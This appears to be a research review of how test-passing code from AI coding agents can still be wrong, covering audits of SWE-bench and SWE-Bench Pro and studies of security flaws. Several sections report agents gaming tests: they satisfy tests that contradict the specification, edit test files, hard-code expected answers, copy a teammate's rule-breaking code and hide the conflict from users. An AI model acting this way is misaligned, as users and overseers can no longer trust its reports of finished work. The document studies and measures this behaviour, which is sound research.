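An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, followed agents for longer as they tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips. The agents could see how fast each program ran by itself. The hidden measure was the training speed of whole AI models that used the program. The visible measure had improved without the hidden one on 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps and on 57.8% after 100.

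The team counted all of these cases as reward hacking, which is probably too harsh. If a small program takes up 2% of the total running time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, and ordinary variation between runs could hide that. But the result shows that more steps produced more improvements that made no measurable difference in use.

### What produces a gap

In the main study, Zhao and colleagues use an equally strict definition, describing any positive gap as evidence that the agent has gamed the visible tests. They cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and others that almost any stand-in for a true goal can be exploited. The proof shows that exploitation is possible, but not that it explains a particular gap.

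The researchers' own inspection of the programs suggests that most cases arose because an agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. Deliberate exploits were rare. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. The researchers say this failure was not deliberate.

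Combined features are also harder to get right, whatever the agent is aiming for, as were Dijkstra's programs with many components. If each feature of a database works in 90% of its uses and failures are independent, tests that combine three features will pass only about 73% of the time (0.9³), a gap of 17 percentage points even if the agent never saw a test. To measure how much of the gap they found comes from working towards the visible tests, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of agents that had no visible tests.

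On the C compiler task, 61 of the 299 hidden tests contain invalid programs that a compiler should refuse to compile, rather than combinations of features from the visible tests, such as arithmetic and pointers. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but refused nothing would pass 238 hidden tests, or 80%, for a gap of 20 points. An AI-built compiler that had never been tuned to SpecBench lost points mostly by accepting invalid programs. These tests are fair because refusing invalid programs is part of a compiler's job, but a compiler can fail them without any gaming. In other benchmarks, auditors have found hidden tests that were wrong.

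Other researchers require more evidence of reward hacking than a program passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), an AI judge must also find that the program copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with human judgement. The researchers gave three coding agents, all now old, 154 hard programming problems and reviewed every program that an automatic check had flagged. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, nine programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. The reviewers classified four of these as honest attempts, two as containing the expected answers, and three as relying on rules of thumb that do not work in general. Each honest attempt had failed only one hidden test. Three other programs also relied on rules of thumb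 but passed every test, including the hidden ones. Nine cases are too few for a firm rate, but they show that when a program passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one, it is better to read the code than to judge the agent from the test results alone.

The SpecBench researchers also had a commercial interest in AIDE, one of the methods they compared. They work at Weco AI, which describes its product as "powered by the AIDE algorithm". According to AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, two of the four, Zhengyao Jiang and Yuxiang Wu, are the company's chief executive and chief technology officer. The results don't consistently favour AIDE. It had the best hidden scores with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode, and it selected the stored answers over a genuine compiler.

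### Revising code until the tests pass

An agent may pass a test on the first attempt or only after revising its code in response to a failure. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how much this difference matters, using 449 real issues from Python projects. For each issue, a model wrote a fix and a visible test based on the issue's description. The hidden tests came from the projects' developers.

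With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the fixes passed the visible test without revision, but 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The researchers then let the model revise the remaining 220 fixes, or their tests, up to 15 times. Another 22 fixes passed the visible test, but 14 (64%) failed the hidden ones. One of the other eight had already solved its issue before revision, and revision broke two fixes that had worked. Revision therefore added 22 visible passes but a net total of only five solved issues.

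The 220 fixes that failed at first were probably for harder issues or had worse tests, so revision doesn't account for the whole difference between 22% and 64%. Hiding the test's code from the model and telling it only whether the test had passed did not solve the problem. Of the 18 fixes that then went from failing to passing that test, 13 failed the hidden tests. Both models in the study are old, and newer ones may do better, but an owner still has reason to trust late passes less than early ones when an agent has spent many attempts on the same few tests.

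Working against good tests can also produce large, real gains. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild an interactive data table in a different programming framework and deliver it as a library, meaning code that other programs can reuse. A suite of 222 tests compared the library's behaviour with the original's. In six runs the agents had no access to the tests, and their libraries passed between 148 and 189. In the other 12, the agents could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but could not read the tests' code. Eleven of these runs produced libraries that passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the suite, and its library passed 161.

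The tests were correct, so the higher scores reflect behaviour that worked. But the tests had to operate the table through a demonstration page, and in seven of the eleven near-perfect runs the agent had put some of the behaviour directly into that page. The library's own version of that behaviour was unused or missing. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues emptied parts of the library and ran the tests again, much as Niedermayr and colleagues did to find pseudo-tested methods. In one run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed with the library's resizing code removed. In a run where the page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

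Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, since the agents met every tested requirement honestly. The agents left out a requirement that the instructions stated but no test checked. They also seem to have relied on the suite instead of doing their own checks. The Claude agent wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access to the suite, and none in the six runs with it. The experiment covers only one task, so it can't establish how common either pattern is.

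### Tests that contradict the specification

An agent may fail a hidden test because of an honest mistake. Some researchers avoid that ambiguity by using visible tests that no correct program can pass, such as the shop's wrong test for an order of 100. A pass then shows that the agent put the test above the specification, and an agent that follows the specification ends up with a lower pass count.

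Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of two existing benchmarks so that they conflicted with the specification. They told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. On issues from real projects, GPT-5 still passed the altered tests in 76% of tasks when one expected value was wrong, and in 54% when the suite contained two contradictory checks. On short programming problems with one wrong value, the rate was 2.9%.

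On short problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under loosely worded instructions to 1% under the strictest. On the real projects, letting an agent end a task by asking for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though this had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced the rate almost to zero, but the agents then also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still fit the program to a wrong test.

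Averaged over all the models, letting agents submit several times with feedback raised the pass rate from 80% to 83% on the ordinary tasks and from 33% to 38% on the impossible ones. When an agent keeps working until more tests pass, some of the extra passes may therefore come from violating the specification.

More recent models differ widely in how they handle a wrong test. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Each model attempted every task six times under slightly different conditions. The table shows how often each model satisfied the wrong test or edited the test file, and how often its report then explained the conflict clearly.

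| Model | Broke the specification or edited tests | Explained the conflict clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 (65%) | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 (69%) | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 (69%) | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 (86%) | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 |

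Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus had the same rate, but would leave their users in very different positions. Kimi usually reported the wrong test to the user, who could then correct it. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained the conflict clearly, so its users would have seen only a full set of passes.

Ozer and Nti had told the agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and no program could satisfy both. When the researchers added a sentence giving the specification priority and telling agents to leave the contradictory test failing and report it, the rate fell to 0 in 280 attempts across all seven models. Much of the behaviour in these small tasks therefore looks like a choice between conflicting instructions. That explanation fits the 2025 results on real projects less well, because those agents had already been told to put the specification first.

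Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, isolated the effect of telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence in the prompt, 30 of 68 agents broke the rules to satisfy a faulty test, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Users give agents much the same message when they tell them to keep working until the tests pass.

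Vaid also tested teams of agents that shared a record of their work. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's rule-breaking code had been accepted, 94% broke the rule too. Claude Opus 5.5 again followed the rule every time. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied such code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These rates can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore specifications in ordinary work, where most tests don't contradict the rules. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also argue that an obvious contradiction may lead an agent to treat the task as broken and repair it openly, which is hard to call cheating. Results from EvilGenie suggest that faulty tests do lead agents to write expected answers into the program. Agents did so in 9 of 27 attempts on nine problems whose tests rejected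 some valid answers, compared with 4 of 435 attempts on the clear problems.

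## Audits of the tests in AI coding benchmarks

Hidden tests are a better measure of a program than visible ones only if the hidden tests are correct. AI companies rank their coding agents on public benchmarks, and human programmers wrote most of the hidden tests in them. In 2025 and 2026, several groups checked how often those tests accept wrong code and reject correct code.

### How SWE-bench scores a fix

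Most of these audits concern SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, and its successors. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or a request) that the project's developers resolved with a pull request. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the human fix, and has to produce a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that decide whether the patch counts:

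- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once somebody has resolved the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, and check that the patch has not broken anything else.

The agent can run the project's existing tests but cannot see the new tests from the pull request. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks solved.

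If the shop's discount bug were a SWE-bench task, the issue might describe a missing 10% discount on an order of exactly 100. The fail-to-pass test would check that this order costs 90. The pass-to-pass tests would cover orders of 50 and 200, which the old code already handled.

Before the makers of such a benchmark add a task, they check that the old code fails the tests and the human-written fix passes them. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, this check shows that an agent can solve the task. It doesn't show that every correct patch will pass or that every wrong one will fail.

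### What false passes and false fails do to a score

Suppose an agent's patch gives the shop's discount only on orders from 100 to 200. The tests accept the patch because orders of 50, 100 and 200 come out right, but an order of 500 has lost its discount, so the result is a false pass. A false fail can happen if the human fix moved the calculation into a new function, `discounted_total`, and the fail-to-pass test calls that function by name. An agent that corrects the comparison in the old function has fixed the bug, but the test fails because it can't find `discounted_total`.

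False passes raise a score and false fails lower it. Let s be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, a the chance that the tests accept a wrong patch, and r the chance that they reject a correct one. Then

score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a.

The table uses a = 20% and r = 10%, which are illustrative.

| Tasks really solved | Score | Share of accepted patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 47% |
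| 50% | 55% | 18% |
| 80% | 76% | 5% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% |

The same tests make weak agents look better than they are and strong agents look worse. With these rates, the two errors cancel when an agent really solves two-thirds of the tasks. A real improvement from 20% to 80% appears as a rise of 42 points instead of 60, so imperfect tests can hide progress as well as exaggerate it.

The formula treats the errors as equally likely on every task, but some tasks have tests that reject nearly every correct patch, and others have tests that reject none.

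### Earlier benchmarks of short programs

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, measured false passes, or wrong programs that pass all the tests, in 2022 while developing AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. False passes made up about 30% of passing programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and about 60% on APPS, a larger collection. DeepMind then generated extra tests for its own set of contest problems, which cut the rate there from 62% to 4%.

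A year later, a project called EvalPlus gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. Models' scores fell by up to 19% of their old value when each model had one attempt at a problem, and by up to 29% when one correct attempt out of 100 was enough. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites EvalPlus as a forerunner of its work on SWE-bench, where the programs are much larger and good tests are harder to write.

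### Patches that SWE-bench Verified accepted

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench, mainly those whose tests could reject correct solutions. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that passed the review.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) checked for false passes among the 877 patches from three agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. When they ran each project's complete test suite instead, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the human fix passed.

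The researchers then used differential testing, which runs two programs on the same input and compares the results. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions whose behaviour either the agent's patch or the human fix could affect. It then prompts a language model with both versions to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. To exclude tests that fail at random, they ran each test 20 times on both versions. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

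Some of the 260 may be correct, because an agent can legitimately solve a problem differently from a human. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of them by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because the issue didn't say how the program should behave where the two versions differed. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong and that this inflated the agents' scores by about six points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would put the share of wrong patches at about 31%.

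One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating an ordinary point such as (1, 2) failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests but also allowed points with coordinates that were actually imaginary. PatchDiff produced a test that tried to create such a point, and only the human version rejected it.

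Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else, as this one did. Half of the 22 also passed the project's full test suite, so running more of the existing tests would not have exposed those patches.

### SWE-ABS and the leaderboard

Yu and colleagues tried to strengthen the tests for all 500 tasks. Their method, SWE-ABS, has two steps.

The first step adds tests for code that the existing tests don't reach. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the human fix and the original tests, then rewrites any that depend on incidental details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program traces which nearby lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 writes further tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

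The second step uses mutants, which here are versions of the human fix with a plausible mistake added. For example, one human fix made a file reader recognise the word "NO" in any mixture of capitals and small letters. A mutant recognised only "NO" and "no", and passed because the existing tests used no other capitalisation. For each mutant, models vote on whether it behaves differently from the human fix. If it does and still passes, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it. If it behaves the same but fails, GPT-5 loosens the test it failed.

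Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 agents ranked highest at the end of 2025. Of these, 2,184 patches (19.8%) failed, which lowered the agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points. On half of the tasks, at least one accepted patch failed.

Asking GPT-5 for more tests lowered the average score by 10.3 points, which was most of the total drop. Adding tests for lines that had not been reached brought the drop to 11.3 points, and using the mutants brought it to 14.6. The small contribution from coverage is consistent with the measurements of test suites, in which code could run without any test checking the result.

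The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place, and the second-place agent moved up to first. All 30 agents changed places, but the ranking was already fragile. Only 8.4 points had separated the first agent from the thirtieth, and on a benchmark of 500 tasks, chance alone can easily move such scores by two points. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same tests, rejected only 105 of the patches and still changed the places of 24 agents.

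### Whether the added tests are right

Adding tests can catch wrong solutions that previously passed, but it can also cause correct solutions to fail. Yu and colleagues inspected the added tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks whose tests enforced details of the human fix. One of these tasks was to fix a crash in the testing tool pytest when it tried to display binary data. The human fix also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and an added test rejected anything longer, though the issue set no limit.

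The researchers corrected these tests before they calculated the 19.8%. Without the 53 tasks, the tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, so those tasks account for less than a quarter of the rejections.

Some of the other rejections are debatable. One issue was a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The added tests rejected 25 patches for not converting numeric passwords to text. Yu and colleagues call these patches wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. Wang and colleagues might have classed the patches as undecided.

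Zhang and colleagues used a stricter standard in their audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training coding agents. They counted an accepted patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed the judgement. The script had to give the same output on the old code and the human fix but a different output on the patch, which showed that the patch had changed something the human fix left alone. They found that 26.1% of the accepted patches were wrong by this standard, even though it misses incomplete fixes.

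| Audit | Accepted patches | How the researchers identified wrong ones | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | inspected a sample by hand | 11% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | ran added tests | 20%, or 15% without the 53 tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 | two models and a confirming script | 26% |

The highest figure may be too high. Two of the paper's authors each checked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches without seeing the verdicts. One found 10 of them incorrect, and the other found 12. At those rates, the share would be between 17% and 21%, although 15 patches are too few for a reliable estimate. The patches also came from a small model, which probably makes more mistakes than the agents in the other two audits.

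All three audits treat the developers' fix as correct. If that fix contains a mistake, a correct patch will differ from it and may look wrong. This is probably uncommon, because the developers had merged these fixes into widely used projects, but one audit of a later benchmark found a case.

### OpenAI's audit of failed problems

OpenAI's audit started from failures, whereas an audit of accepted patches can find only false passes. OpenAI took the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

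| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A narrow test passes only solutions written in one particular way. One task, based on an issue in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was to add type information to diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue, so a correct patch without a function of that name fails immediately.

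A wide test checks for behavior that the issue doesn't describe. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies to the 138 problems in the audit, though people often misread it as covering all of SWE-bench Verified. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model, o3, kept failing them, which can happen when a test rejects correct patches. The other 362 problems probably have fewer false fails, because o3 solved them consistently, but they could have any number of false passes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the benchmark's overall error rate as relatively low.

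Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in SWE-Gym without first selecting tasks that models had failed. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those their model never solved had tests that reject correct patches, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When the researchers added missing requirements to the descriptions of faulty tasks, the model solved them in about two more attempts out of eight. For one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven.

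Narrow and wide tests both reject some correct patches, so the audit suggests that SWE-bench Verified understates what agents can do. If all 82 faulty problems rejected every correct patch, a perfect agent would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left only 2.7 percentage points for improvement.

Some agents nevertheless solve problems that should be nearly impossible, because they memorized the human fix during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` setting that the description doesn't explicitly require, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned about the setting from a later version of Django. On tasks like these, a higher score may mean only that an agent has memorized more of the projects. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

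### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, many of which require changes to several files. Its makers added written requirements to each issue so agents would know what the tests check. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The estimate lies between two counts. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed their reports judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Separately, software engineers reviewed the same 286, five to a task, and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, so they leave out any faults among the 445 that the filter passed over. OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

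| Category | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | they enforce details that the instructions don't specify | false fail |
| Underspecified prompt | the instructions omit something that the tests require | false fail |
| Low-coverage tests | they check too little of the requested feature | false pass |
| Misleading prompt | the instructions point to the wrong behaviour | false fail |

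Other audits differ on which kind of error is more common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a February 2026 blog post, emphasises lenient tests, based on 100 randomly chosen tasks that its author examined with Claude's help. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one.

The post also describes a task in which the human code was wrong. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, has an operator that should be true when a value is not in a list. The developers accidentally made it do the opposite and fixed it later. The benchmark's tests date from before the fix, so they require "false" for a value that isn't in the list, and an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

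VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, ran ten agent configurations on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge the patches. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. At those rates, a perfect agent would score only 76% by the earlier formula, yet OpenAI reports that the best models had already reached 80.3%. Either 30 tasks were too few to represent the benchmark, the judge made mistakes, or some agents passed strict tests by remembering the human fix.

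The most thorough audit comes from Scale AI, which publishes the benchmark's code, and the AI company Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and discarding another 89. Not all of these tasks had wrong tests. In 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the files that control grading, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests when it needed only a few. Another 15 had new wording that corrected no fault. In 141 tasks, the tests required something that the instructions didn't state, and in 34 they checked too little.

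When the tests checked for a requirement that the instructions didn't state, engineers added it to the instructions and left the tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests, which showed that someone could pass them without guessing.

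One repaired task was to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests required "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No agent configuration had solved the task before the repair, and all five that the team examined solved it afterwards.

Although Claude Opus 5 passed the tests for 99.4% of the 642 tasks left in the revised benchmark, those tests may still accept many incorrect patches. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks because their tests were too weak, but their engineers wrote almost no new tests for the others. Yu and colleagues had earlier strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro. For 97 of those tasks, at least one previously accepted patch failed the stronger tests.

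The audits disagree partly because the auditors examined different things. Auditors who investigate failures mostly find tests that are too strict. To find weak tests, they have to examine patches that passed or try to write incorrect patches that pass. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, including the hidden requirements that its tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

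### What carries over to ordinary projects

People wrote SWE-bench's tests, the benchmark's makers ran them against known fixes, and the agents could not adjust their code to the new tests. Even so, between about a tenth and a quarter of the accepted patches in these audits were wrong. False passes are probably more common when an agent writes the tests for its own code and can run them as it works.

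The rate for a particular project could still be lower. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. A project's owner can also run the complete test suite after every change, not just the few test files SWE-bench uses. In their study, this caught 68 of the roughly 97 patches they estimated were wrong. It would help a project with a large suite written by people more than one whose tests all came from the agent.

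Even a low rate of wrongly accepted changes adds up over a long project. If 5% of accepted changes were wrong, 400 changes would introduce about 20 faults. By definition, none of these faults would make a test fail at the time, so the pass count would keep rising.

False fails work differently in ordinary projects because the agent can usually read the tests. An agent that sees a test import `get_annotation` will create a function with that name, and the test will pass. This does little harm when the requirement is only arbitrary. But if the test is wrong, like the one for Flipt's operator, the agent may make the program wrong to pass it. The same test would lower an honest agent's benchmark score but raise the project's pass count. False fails partly offset false passes in a benchmark, but both kinds of faulty test can end up as passes in an ordinary project, so errors will mostly inflate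 the count.

An owner can adapt the auditors' methods. Investigating failing tests, as most programmers do, mainly reveals tests that are too strict. To estimate how many passes are false, the owner has to check a random sample of features whose tests all pass against the specification. If 5 of 50 such features were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. This estimate is imprecise, but further passes from the same tests would not provide even a rough one.

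The blind check that Dan and colleagues used can also find wrong tests. The owner gives the specification, without the code or the tests, to another programmer or a different model and runs the existing tests on the result. The shop's wrong test would fail on a correct second version, and the owner would then look up the rule. The check would miss an error if both authors misread the specification in the same way, and it takes a lot of work for anything larger than a single feature.

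Strengthening the tests automatically costs less than having engineers review them. SWE-ABS averaged 18.5 minutes and $2.50 per task, while the 23 engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours. But SWE-ABS needs a human-written fix to treat as correct, and the owner of a new agent-built program usually has nothing comparable.

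## Test-passing code judged by reviewers, security checks and later use

The audits of SWE-bench checked accepted patches by running more tests or comparing them with a human fix. Other researchers have asked whether a project's maintainers would accept code that passes its tests, whether an attacker could exploit it, and whether developers later had to undo it. These standards expose problems that tests miss, but they are imperfect too. Reviewers also reject code for its style, and developers don't undo a change over a fault they haven't noticed.

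### Eighteen issues from two open-source projects

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a small study called *Research Update* in August 2025. In the study, an agent attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each issue. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, and could not see the tests the developers had written for their own solutions. It passed all of an issue's tests in 38% of attempts.

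The researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged none of the attempts fit to merge as it stood, though four had passed the tests.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
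| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with a working core function, which is what the tests were meant to check. On the other points, the passing attempts were about as bad as the failing ones. But four passing attempts is a very small sample. If half of all passing attempts were fit to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about one time in 16.

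One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed 26 tests and did the same job as the developers' version, but it lacked adequate tests and documentation, broke formatting rules and ignored a helper function that the project already had. METR estimated that a person could fix these problems in 15 minutes. On another task, the agent's function returned a list where the developers' returned nothing. No test covered the difference, and the reviewer could not tell from the issue which was right.

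The four passing attempts needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time people had originally spent on the issues. By this rough estimate, much of the work was done once an attempt passed the tests. Both projects are large and strict about documentation and style, so the owner of a small private program might accept code that they would reject.

### Project maintainers as judges

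METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study with better judges. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know which patches came from people and were told to overlook missing tests.

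Reviewers are inconsistent, so the researchers mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of the issues, its adjusted score would be 50%.

The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average, down from 35 points before the adjustment. These two averages imply that the maintainers accepted about four in ten of the AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human ones.

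The baseline includes only 47 human patches, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted difference between about 15 and 29 points. The difference also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had a single reviewer, so its figure may partly reflect how strict that person is.

A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the program would misbehave. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. GPT-5 did much worse than Anthropic's models on quality, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality. The audits of SWE-bench found only a minority of accepted patches to be wrong, so many of the maintainers' objections were probably about how the code was written.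 These objections still matter in a program that an agent will extend for months, because tangled code makes later changes harder without causing any test to fail.

The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. METR doesn't rule out that they could have satisfied the maintainers with better instructions. Benchmark scores also seemed to be rising faster than acceptance by maintainers, by 9.6 points a year. But the estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the researchers counted only models that had been the best of their time, so it's unclear whether the gap between the two measures is growing.

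### Why functional tests miss security flaws

Functional tests check that a program does what somebody asked for, but a secure program must also block actions that nobody asked it to allow. Suppose a shop's website shows each order at an address that ends in the order number. The tests log in as a customer, open that customer's order and check the total, and they all pass. If the code never checks who owns the order, anyone can change the number in the address and read a stranger's order. Adding more tests of totals and discounts wouldn't reveal this flaw, because none of them would request another customer's order.

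Code can return the right answer and still be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a password check that an agent wrote for Django. When an account has no usable password, the secure version performs a dummy calculation so that the rejection takes as long as any other. The agent's version rejected the login immediately, which lets an attacker work out which usernames exist. Because both versions reject the login, a test that checks only the answer cannot detect the flaw.

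*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Kimi K3 that wrote code to import uploaded archives of files in YAML, a common text format for data. The agent wrote its own checks, and their number grew from 27 to 33 after it found and fixed a fault with corrupt archives. The finished code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. Its YAML reader allowed an uploaded file to create objects of any type, which can let an attacker run code on the server. This was the most dangerous fault in the code, and it was present both before and after the repair that raised the number of checks. Two other agents chose the safe reader from the same library.

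### How much working code is secure

Both benchmarks start from real vulnerabilities that have since been fixed. The researchers remove the relevant code, ask an agent, without mentioning security, to write the feature, and run two hidden sets of tests on the result. The functional tests use the feature normally, while the security tests check for the original vulnerability, often by attempting an attack.

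Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports on a July 2026 study in which Ilya Kabanov of the research firm The Weather Report reran SusVibes, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, on four newer models. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding security flaws in software, discloses in *Capability Without Security* that it initiated and funded the study, and says The Weather Report kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions. The table shows the results beside those of the two academic teams. LSCBench is the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

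| Benchmark and models | Tasks | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, four models from 2025 | 186 | 13–57% | 4–13% |
| SusVibes, four models from 2026 | 200 | 83–95% | 24–36% |
| LSCBench, six models from 2026 | 450 | 74–91% | 16–25% |

The models did no better in the academic studies than in the research Checkmarx paid for. LSCBench involves a different commercial interest, since several of its developers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the six tested and also helped write the tests. Qwen ranked in the middle of the six.

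All three rows overstate the risk in ordinary code. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* says that in the SusVibes tasks, the natural way to build the feature introduces the flaw, and that the rate on everyday code is probably lower. Both benchmarks also include only tasks where the old, vulnerable code passed the functional tests. Those tests therefore miss the flaw by design, so the results can't show how often an ordinary test suite would catch one. They do show how often an agent avoids a known flaw that the request doesn't mention and the functional tests don't check for.

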